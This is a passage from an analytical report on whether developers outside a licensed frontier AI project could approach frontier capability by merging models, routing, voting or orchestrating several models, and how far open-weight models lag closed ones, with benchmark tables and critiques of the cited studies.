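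TIES and DARE are merging methods designed to reduce interference. Interference occurs when training has moved the same parameter in opposite directions in different specialist models, so adding the changes cancels part of what each model learned.

This arithmetic makes sense only if each parameter has the same function in every model. When two models have different numbers of layers, or layers of different widths, many parameters have no counterpart. Even in models of identical shape, the same function usually ends up in different parameters if the models were trained separately from scratch, so averaging them would mix unrelated values. Merging also requires access to the parameters. As Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) points out, that rules out closed frontier models, which outsiders can combine only through their answers.

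Model size is less of an obstacle to merging. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes merges of 671-billion-parameter models in the DeepSeek-V3 family. The software works through 91,991 blocks of parameters one at a time. One of the two machines used to test the merged models had eight H100 chips, half the number that the MIRI team's plan would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

### How much each extra specialist adds

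Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a rule that predicts the benefit of merging. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned specialists in nine fields: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then built 10,866 merged models from different combinations and measured each one's loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token in text it has not seen. Averaged over the possible combinations of k specialists on a base with N parameters, the results fit this formula closely:

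expected loss = floor(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

The floor is the loss that a merged model would approach with an unlimited number of specialists. It falls as the base model gets larger. A(N) determines how much adding specialists can lower the loss, and in most fields it changes little with the size of the base model. The last term, b, is a small correction, close to zero in most fields under plain averaging.

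If b is zero, a single specialist's loss is A above the floor. Merging five specialists reduces that excess to A/5, which achieves 80% of the possible gain, and merging nine reduces it to A/9, which achieves 89%. A tenth would add about one percentage point. The measurements show a similar pattern. Five specialists provided about 85% of the gain from nine, and six provided about 90%.

The 1/k pattern follows from averaging. Each specialist's changes to the base model have a part that all the specialists share and a part unique to that specialist. Averaging k specialists keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the unique parts by k. Close to the base model, the extra loss from random deviations is roughly proportional to their variance, so it also falls as 1/k. As k grows, the merge approaches the base model plus the shared part alone. An equally weighted merge of many specialists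 is therefore a generalist that has learned what they have in common, but it may lose much of what made each one good at its own subject.

The floor depends on the size of the base, so adding specialists can't make up for a much smaller base. Going from one specialist to nine cut the average loss from 0.816 to 0.739 with a base of 0.5 billion parameters, and from 0.493 to 0.430 with a base of 32 billion. One specialist on the larger base had a much lower loss than nine on the smaller one. The gap between the two sizes barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31, so merging would not help an outsider catch up much if the licensed project merged specialists too.

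Merging can make up for a smaller difference in size. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.49 both for nine merged specialists on the 7-billion-parameter base and for one specialist on the 32-billion-parameter base. If both bases were trained on the same number of tokens, that would be a compute-equivalent gain of four to five. But this comparison overstates the benefit of merging, because the single specialist is chosen at random and most of the test is outside its field. Even with an unlimited number of specialists, the smaller base's loss would fall only to about 0.485, well above the 0.430 that nine specialists achieve on the larger base.

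The experiment provides limited evidence about the frontier for two reasons. The specialists learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, so part of their skill came from a much larger training run. Wang and colleagues also compared the merged models with the same base fine-tuned on all the fields at once, rather than with a frontier model. The merged models performed almost as well as that jointly trained model. Once the specialists existed, combining nine of them took less than 50 minutes of GPU time even for the largest base, although a licensing agreement might still count the merge as a new training run.

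A lower average loss also doesn't guarantee a better score on a particular task. In a separate test with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, single specialists averaged 41.1% across a range of benchmarks and a merge of all five averaged 46.9%. But the merge did much worse than the best specialist in several fields:

| Benchmark | Best single specialist | All five merged |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.8% | 27.2% |
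| HumanEval+ (programming) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54.5% | 25.1% |

A developer trying to match the frontier in one field would do better to use the specialist alone.

Merging can also fail abruptly. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* (2026) reports that the scores of several standard methods collapsed at around five models as the models became more different. Wang and colleagues saw no such collapse with up to 16 specialists on a 3-billion-parameter base, possibly because they trained their main set of specialists with one recipe, which would keep the weight changes similar in size. Results are likely to be less predictable when a developer merges public models with unknown histories.

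### Searching for a better recipe

A merge can weight its models unequally, but finding good weights by hand is slow. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, and started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B.

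Akiba and colleagues' program generates a set of recipes that each specify how much weight to give every parent model and what share of its changes to keep. It builds the merged models, tests them on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese, and uses the best recipes to generate new ones. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the best model on 250 other problems. They counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

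| Model | Score on Japanese mathematics |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES with standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% |

The evolved merge solved some problems that all three parent models had failed, and it slightly outscored GPT-3.5. It was still 27 points behind GPT-4, which was then a year old. The search took little compute, around 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP across all trials if each answer took 300 tokens.

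Merging combined the mathematical and Japanese skills that the parent models had separately. The merged model had not learned harder mathematics, since one parent already scored 83.2% on similar problems in English and failed in Japanese partly because it misread the questions or replied in the wrong language. Merging could be valuable to a developer serving a smaller language or an unusual profession, where even a frontier model may have had little specialised training, but it doesn't supply an ability that none of the parents has.

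Weak parent models also limited the result when Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13-billion-parameter models. The merged model scored 31.2%, far above its parents' 13.2% and 8.0% but well below the 7-billion-parameter merge. Akiba and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger models' base, Llama 2, which was weaker at mathematics than Mistral-7B despite being larger.

The recipe mattered far more here than in the scaling-law experiments, where the standard methods differed by only about 2% when eight specialists were merged. One likely reason is that the Japanese parent had been trained on another 100 billion tokens, which moved it much further from the base than ordinary fine-tuning would. The search therefore kept more of that model's changes. It also selected weights that added up to nearly 2, which amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them.

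According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation finds merging recipes about as good as those from evolutionary search, with far fewer tests. It uses the results so far to predict which recipe to try next. Both methods need problems with known answers, so a developer can tune a merge more easily for mathematics than for open-ended work.

### Stitching layers together

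A developer can also combine models by keeping each layer's parameters intact and changing the order in which data passes through the layers. For example, a stitched model might send a question through most of one model's layers and then alternate between layers from two models. In principle, the two models need no common ancestor, but a layer works properly only on the kind of signal that its neighbours in the original model produce.

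Akiba and colleagues found that a model stitched together with a standard hand-written recipe scored 0% on the Japanese mathematics test. Evolutionary search raised the score to 36.4% by choosing which layers to include and rescaling the signal between them. The best parent scored 30.0%. But the evolved model averaged 53.2% on general Japanese tests, lower than any parent.

Applying the method to the evolved merge raised its mathematics score from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of eight problems out of 250, which could be due to chance. Its general Japanese score fell from 70.5% to 66.2%, and the model grew from 7 to 10 billion parameters, so each token took more computation. Some of the benefit of stitching may come from leaving out harmful layers, because deleting one layer from the 13-billion-parameter mathematics model raised its score from 8% to 10%.

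The rescaling stopped working when one of the models had been fine-tuned for much longer. So far, therefore, stitching is of little help to a developer who wants to combine unrelated open models.

### Merged models compared with the frontier

Merging came closest to frontier systems when it combined reasoning models. In early 2025, FuseAI's *FuseO1-Preview* combined three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters. The merged model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.4% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 79.2% for o1, then one of the best models available. But one of the three original models, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6% on its own, so merging added at most 1.4 points.

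Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of distillation and merging more clearly in *TinyR1-32B-Preview*. They fine-tuned three copies of the same Qwen model on R1's solutions, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on science. They then merged the three and compared the result with a single copy fine-tuned on all the data.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
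|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.6% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Specialist in the field | 73.1% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| One model trained on all the data | 75.3% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Merged model | 78.1% | 61.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 71.5% |

The merged model almost matched its teacher, R1, on mathematics with a twentieth of the total parameters, and came within about a point of o1's published score. It beat the jointly trained model by 2.8 points on mathematics and about matched it on the other two tests. Most of its ability came from distillation, which had already taken the starting model to 72.6%. It scored 6.5 points below R1 on the science questions, and its answers were 19% to 62% longer than R1's across the three tests.

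Sun and colleagues say that merging took 4 GPU-hours, compared with 740 for the joint training. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the specialists. With it included, the recipe took 744 GPU-hours, or about $1,500, so a developer starting from scratch would save nothing. A developer who downloaded specialists that other people had already trained would save compute. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 744 GPU-hours come to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the MIRI team's proposed limit on post-training.

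*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim, that merging can reach "frontier-level reasoning" without training. Its main example merges Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a version that another developer had fine-tuned on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports that the merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85.5% for the original Qwen model, and ranked sixth among 1,252 models on a public leaderboard.

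The model card, FINAL-Bench's *Darwin 27B Opus*, shows a serious flaw in that score. The merged model first answered 148 of the 198 questions correctly, or 74.7%. The testers then retried only the 50 questions it had got wrong, taking a vote among eight new answers to each and sometimes adding a further check. This corrected 24 of them and raised the score to 86.9%. A user with a new question wouldn't know whether the answer needed a retry, and the testers didn't retry the correct answers, some of which a second vote might have changed to wrong ones. Since each question has four options, random guessing on those 50 would have raised the score to about 81%.

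Even if the 86.9% score is accurate, it would not have matched the frontier, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% about five months earlier. The leaderboard's top ten in April 2026 included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The reported improvement over the original Qwen model is equivalent to fewer than three additional correct answers.

Kim and colleagues accept that merging can't supply a skill that both parents lack, and that their strongest results need parents built from the same base model. New skills therefore have to come from further training, which in the most successful merges of 2025 used the outputs of a much larger model. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so anyone could generate such outputs. If the strongest models were available only through the licensed project's restricted API, outsiders would find it harder to produce specialist models worth merging.

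## Experiments that combine the answers of several models

When models are closed or too different to merge, a developer can still combine their answers. This could solve problems that one model would keep failing over repeated attempts, if models from different developers make different mistakes.

### Four methods on one question

Suppose a user asks how many days passed between the fall of the Berlin Wall and German reunification. The right answer is 328, the number of days from 9 November 1989 to 3 October 1990. A developer has three models. Model A uses the right dates but leaves out a 30-day month when adding up the days, so it answers 298. Models B and C count correctly but use the wrong end date, 1 July 1990, when the two German states adopted a common currency, so both answer 234.

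A router picks one model before any of them has answered. For example, it might recognise a history question and send it to A, which has the best record in history. The developer pays for only one answer per question, and the score is 298.

With voting, all three models answer and the most common answer wins. Here 234 wins by two votes to one.

With aggregation, another model reads the three drafts and writes a new answer. It may detect that they disagree about the date of reunification, use A's date, recount the days and answer 328. It may also follow the majority or make a new mistake.

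In trained orchestration, one model, the orchestrator, plans the work. It could get only the two dates from A, pass them to B to count the days and have C check the result. The developer trains the orchestrator by rewarding plans that lead to right answers.

Routing and voting had no chance on this question, since all three models' answers were wrong.

### Ten open models against Gemini 3 Pro

The strongest claim for combining open models comes from *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, January 2026), which describes JiSi, a system that uses routing and aggregation. With ten open models, JiSi averaged 72.15 on nine benchmarks, compared with 71.00 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then about two months old. JiSi's answers cost 47% as much as Gemini 3 Pro's.

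JiSi involves no training. It relies on a bank of old questions that records how each model answered, how many tokens it used and whether it was right. When a new question arrives, JiSi finds similar questions in the bank and selects the models that did best on them. Those models answer, and JiSi compares their answers and token counts with the ones in the bank. This second comparison helps because questions with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, it is trivial to prove that every large even number is the sum of two odd numbers, but when the paper appeared, nobody had proved that every large even number is the sum of two primes. If only one model then scores above a threshold, JiSi returns its answer. Otherwise, a model with a good record on related questions combines the best answers into one.

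The table compares JiSi with Gemini and with whichever of the ten open models did best on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | JiSi | Best single open model | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| LiveMathBench (competition mathematics) | 81.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 89.3 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.7 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
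| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 27.6 | 27.2 | 33.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (university subjects) | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 53.7 | 54.0 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 88.4 | 77.8 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs, single response) | 41.3 | 40.7 | 18.0 |
| Average | 72.15 | 70.55 | 71.00 |

Gemini led on five of the nine benchmarks, including all four that depend most on knowledge. JiSi led on LiveMathBench by only one question out of 37, so its higher average depends on Arena-Hard and SWE-bench.

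The SWE-bench result is weak evidence about real software work. In the usual agent format, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved more than 70% of these tasks. Tang and colleagues instead gave each model all the context in one prompt and allowed one response, because aggregation is hard to combine with tool use over many turns. In this format, Gemini scored 18.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only 12.7%, while the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 40.7% by itself. Without SWE-bench, Gemini leads by 77.6 to 76.0.

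Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge which reply is better. Here the judge was DeepSeek-V3-0324, also one of JiSi's ten models. It did not obviously favour its own family, as DeepSeek's models scored only 55% to 65%. But such a judge may rate a reply assembled from several drafts higher even if it is no more correct. If Arena-Hard is also left out, Gemini leads by 78.1 to 74.2.

The question bank also gave JiSi an advantage that it would not have in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues put 70% of each benchmark's questions into the bank and tested the system on the other 30%. Each test question was new but had dozens or hundreds of closely related questions in the bank, so a search for similar questions could largely identify its benchmark. Knowing the benchmark helps in choosing a model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best average of the ten models, 65.59, and using the best open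 model for each benchmark would have raised this to 70.55. That increase is about three quarters of JiSi's gain over Speciale.

Tang and colleagues make a similar objection to a rival method, which takes four answers from the best model for each benchmark and scored 70.66. They call it impractical because questions in real use don't come labelled with a benchmark. JiSi doesn't receive these labels either, but its bank makes the benchmark easy to guess. They also tested JiSi on four kinds of scientific task, again after adding examples of those tasks to the bank. It averaged 27.8, compared with 26.0 for Gemini and 24.2 for the best open model.

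JiSi's lower cost comes from lower token prices. DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.42 per million output tokens and Gemini $6.31, so JiSi could make several calls for each question and still spend less. Hardware could be a bigger obstacle for a developer running the system privately. The ten models have about 5.5 trillion parameters in total. At one byte per parameter, they would need more than four times the memory of 16 H100 chips, the MIRI team's limit for unmonitored hardware. The developer would have to use fewer models or repeatedly load and unload them.

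Even so, JiSi came close to a current frontier model in competition mathematics and programming, but trailed it by 16 points on SimpleQA. Speciale alone had also fallen short on tests of broad knowledge.

### An orchestrator for closed frontier models

In June 2026, Sakana AI released Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, two orchestrators that direct a pool of models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users send requests to either one as they would to a single model.

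Fugu chooses one worker at a time. Sakana AI built it by adding a small output layer to an existing language model, which gives each worker a score. The company ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers, then trained Fugu to give higher scores to the workers that succeeded more often. Next, it let Fugu choose a worker at each turn of whole coding tasks, tried many slightly different versions of Fugu's parameters, and combined those that finished the most tasks.

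Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps in ordinary language. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier results it may read. Some of the earlier work is hidden on purpose, because workers that see all of it tend to follow the first worker's approach. Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning. A plan earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer.

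| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best member of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| Reasoning over long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
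| Finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

On the report's 11 benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of these three members on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Its average lead was 1.5 points. The largest gains were in programming, where one model can build something and another can look for faults. In one task, GPT-5.5 set up a package server and reported that it worked. Opus 4.8 then found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a server left over from an earlier attempt, and GPT-5.5 fixed the problem.

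Differences in testing make the smaller gains uncertain. Most of the members' scores come from their developers or from public leaderboards, while Sakana AI tested its own systems. On LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI first repaired a fault in the test software that could reject valid programs, but took the members' scores from an outside site. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored ten points below Opus 4.8, although it could have chosen Opus every time. Either Fugu chose models badly or Opus's published score came from a more helpful scaffold. If the scaffold explains the gap, Fugu-Ultra's real gain over Opus could be larger than 4.5 points.

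Sakana AI also tested Fugu-Ultra on a small piece of AI research, the kind of work that MacAskill's treaty is mainly meant to control. An agent ran 123 experiments to improve the program that trains a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Repeated runs of the same system varied by more than this difference, so the test doesn't show a clear advantage for Fugu-Ultra.

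An excluded developer could copy the training method, because the report describes both orchestrators in detail and the rewards require only tasks with checkable answers and a set of worker models to run. Matching the scores would be much harder, because they build on workers that were already near the frontier. If the developer's best model solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a gain like Fugu-Ultra's would raise that to about 55%.

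Sakana AI has since moved partly in this direction. Its *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presents Fugu Max, which directs the company's largest pool of open and specialised models so far. But the company promotes Fugu Max for good output at the lowest possible cost, and Fugu Ultra v2 for the highest capability.

### An orchestrator for small open models

*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used no closed models. A 4-billion-parameter orchestrator directs five open models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, to answer questions about images such as charts, geometry diagrams and medical scans. A developer could train a 9-billion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens without passing 10²⁴ FLOP, so a similar pool could be legal even under the lowest proposed limit.

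At each step, the orchestrator can reason, give a final answer or send a question to one of the five models. When it sends a question, it also chooses a "skill", a prepared routine for one kind of problem, such as reading charts or counting objects. It can take at most four turns. Wu and colleagues trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning on 9,200 examples, using four Nvidia A100 chips. Even running at maximum speed for a month, those chips would perform only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thirtieth of the MIRI team's limit on post-training.

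The system averaged 70.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5 and 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six of the ten used the same kinds of question as its training data, but it also led on the other four, where it averaged 71.4%, about half a point above both closed models. On MathVision, the hardest reasoning test, it scored 43.4%, far behind GPT-5's 61.5%.

These comparison models were no longer at the frontier when the paper appeared. GPT-5 was at least eight months old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was older. The result shows that a group of small models can match the previous year's best models on a range of image questions.

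Both the training and the skills raised the system's score. With an untrained orchestrator, the system averaged 52.7%, below the 54.7% that the 4-billion-parameter model scored by answering directly. This fits SwarmBench's earlier finding that small models make poor orchestrators, but suggests that a little specialised training can largely correct this. Without the skills, the average fell by 2.7 points, enough to put the system behind both GPT-5 and Gemini.

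Wu and colleagues then added two more models and four more skills without retraining the orchestrator. The average score on four new benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 59.5%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6% and about the same as the open model Kimi K2.5's 59.2%. But they had designed the new skills for these benchmarks, so the improvement will probably be smaller on other kinds of problems.

They also report that the system beat newer models on two tests of tool use. On simulated customer service, it averaged 72.9%, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55.5% for GPT-5.2. On the other test, Opus scored only 16% on tasks with several turns, less than half the score of the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. This odd result may mean that the test set-up didn't suit Opus.

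### Questions that every model gets wrong

Some questions defeat every model in a pool, as the Berlin question did. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the share of such questions, β, to set a limit on routing and voting. A method that returns one member's answer must be wrong whenever all the members are wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

A perfect router, which always returned a right answer if any member had one, would reach this ceiling. Its gain over the best single model would be the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus β. A developer can therefore calculate the largest possible gain before building a router by testing every model on the same questions with known answers.

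Chen measured β on a pool of up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many open models.

| Test | Models | Questions | Questions all models got wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

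The estimates of β are rough because they depend on few questions. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 failures may be grading errors, since a program compared the final answers. An earlier version of Chen's grader had scored one model 26 points too low.

Multiple choice makes the ceiling look higher than it is, because if 52 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Chen gave models 79 of the GPQA questions again without the options, and all of them failed on the same ten (12.7%). The subject matter was the same, so the change of format must explain most of the difference.

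An excluded developer's ceiling may be lower than Chen's. Removing models from a pool can only raise β or leave it unchanged, and a developer limited to open models would lose the ones most likely to solve the hardest questions. Adding more open models may not help much either. Chen describes a simple case in which a share π of questions defeats every model, and each model fails independently on a share a of the rest. With m models,

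β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

If π is 5% and a is 20%, one model fails on 24% of questions. Three models all fail together on 5.8% of questions, and ten on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models after the first few hardly raises the ceiling.

Chen proves that the error correlations between pairs of models, which developers often use to judge a pool, cannot determine β. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one error in common. If all three pairs share the same error, every model fails on that question and the ceiling is 75%. If each pair shares a different error, at least one model gets each question right and the ceiling is 100%. The pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

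Aggregation and orchestration can exceed the ceiling because they can produce an answer that no member gave. Sakana AI describes an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a question about the outcome of a battle in a computer game. Gemini got one of the defence statistics wrong, and GPT applied a rule of the game incorrectly. A second copy of Gemini read both attempts, kept the correct parts of each and reached the right answer. This works best when the models make their errors in different steps and the aggregator can tell which steps are correct. If all the drafts contain the same false claim, they give the aggregator little evidence that it is wrong.

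### Why routers capture so little of the possible gain

The ceilings in Chen's table are 10 to 15 points above the best single model, but in practice routers achieve very little of that gain. Chen trained several on a separate pool of 15 models, using fairly easy questions on which a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. A simple router beat the best single model by half a point, which was within the margin of error, and two more elaborate routers did worse than that model. GPT-5-mini, acting as the router with a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model and so gained nothing. Chen did not train routers on the 67-model pool, so the evidence is weaker for hard questions.

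Larger comparisons give a somewhat better result. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and finds that several recent routers, including commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
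| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect router | 91.6 |

The best router gained about four points, a sixth of what a perfect router would have gained. It did slightly worse than a rule that assigned one model to each dataset. Routers seem to learn which model is good at mathematics or coding, but not which one will solve a particular problem. This is also the most likely explanation for most of JiSi's gain.

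*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests of 21 routers, which had similar accuracy. More training data, larger models for reading the questions and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The paper suggests that the question alone doesn't contain enough information, because a model's difficulties may become clear only once it starts work. It proposes giving the router part of an attempt first. JiSi does something similar when it compares answers and token counts with those in its bank, but when used only as a router it scored just 0.6 points more than the best rival router Tang and colleagues tested.

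The estimated score of a perfect router, one that always picks the best model for each question, can also be too high. If researchers run each model once and pick the best result for each question in hindsight, they count lucky guesses as skill. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) identifies this as a known statistical bias, the "optimizer's curse", and corrects for it. Part of the gap between real routers and a perfect one may therefore be impossible to close.

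### Shared mistakes

Voting works well if the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong one. That is likely when models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

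Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of these shared errors may come from questions with one very tempting wrong option, which would mislead people too. Whatever the cause, a wrong answer wins the vote if enough models choose it.

Outsiders trying to approach the frontier by combining models face a tradeoff. Weaker models make more varied mistakes but are wrong more often, while the strongest open models tend to fail on the same questions. Five of JiSi's ten models came from one company, DeepSeek. A majority vote among all ten scored 61.7, about four points below Speciale alone, and a vote among the best three scored 64.6. In Chen's pool of 15 models, groups of three that voted were on average 10 points less accurate on hard questions than their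 best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out how far shared errors limit a group on true-or-false questions. They assume that every model has the same accuracy α and that the hidden difficulty each model experiences has a correlation of ρ with the difficulty for every other. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate cannot fall below

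Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 limits the group to 88% accuracy. At 0.78, the average correlation Chen measured on MATH-500, the limit is 83%. The true limit may be lower still. A model of this kind, fitted to Chen's data, predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of the MATH-500 questions, less than half the measured share.

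A developer can do better by choosing varied models, if they are about equally good. Chen compared answers from three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best one. On university-level multiple-choice questions, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. On MATH-500, its advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a way to find such a group without using questions with known answers. The researchers gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' replies together. After adjusting for length and the characters used, replies that compress poorly together have less structure in common. Groups of five models chosen for variety on this measure gave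 about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. Part of the reduction may come from questions on which no three models agreed, because the group then gave no answer. An outsider could apply the method cheaply to any collection of open models, but a tenth fewer errors would raise a group's accuracy from 80% to 82% at most.

### If the licensed project combines models too

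Combining answers seems to help weaker and stronger pools of models by similar amounts. JiSi scored 1.6 points more on average than the best open model for each benchmark, and Fugu-Ultra scored 1.5 points more than the best closed one. The benchmarks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but neither result suggests that weaker models gain more. A project with stronger models that used the same methods would probably keep most of its lead.

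The project might have a less varied set of models to combine. Fugu-Ultra drew on models from rival companies with different training data and methods. A project with a monopoly on large training runs would have no such rivals, and its own models would probably share many errors, as models from one company already do. The project could train several models in deliberately different ways, though it would have to divide its compute among them, or it could add the outsiders' open models to its pool.

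Under a monopoly, customers in a country in good standing could also have an orchestrator choose between the project's model and open ones, within the limits of their restricted access. But if one model were much stronger than the rest, the orchestrator would usually do best to send it every hard question, much as GPT-5-mini did in Chen's experiment. The open models would then be most useful as cheap checkers and for work that the project's rules did not allow its own model to do.

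## The record of open models and of systems built outside the frontier laboratories

Developers with far less compute than the leading American companies already compete with them, and several groups track how far behind these developers are. Most of these groups compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can test an open model, and an excluded developer would also start from one.

### How far behind open models are

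Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public.

The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. By 3 December the lags were 93 and 177 days, because a model's lag keeps growing after its release. Some earlier open models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

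A lag in days depends partly on when closed models come out. Suppose the closed record stood at 330 from June until a new model raised it to 340 in September. An open model that scored 329 would count as matching June's frontier, and one that scored 331 as matching September's, though the two are almost equally good. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

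Epoch AI calculates a similar lag from its own index. Between January and May 2026, the best open models were an average of 8 points behind on that index, which Epoch AI equates to four months. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The score comes from a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

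predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch first estimates α and D for every benchmark, then finds the value of C that best fits the model's scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34.

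Epoch warns against using these restricted indexes to compare the speed of progress across fields, because it scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. A lag measured in months largely avoids this problem, since it depends only on when a closed model first reached the same score.

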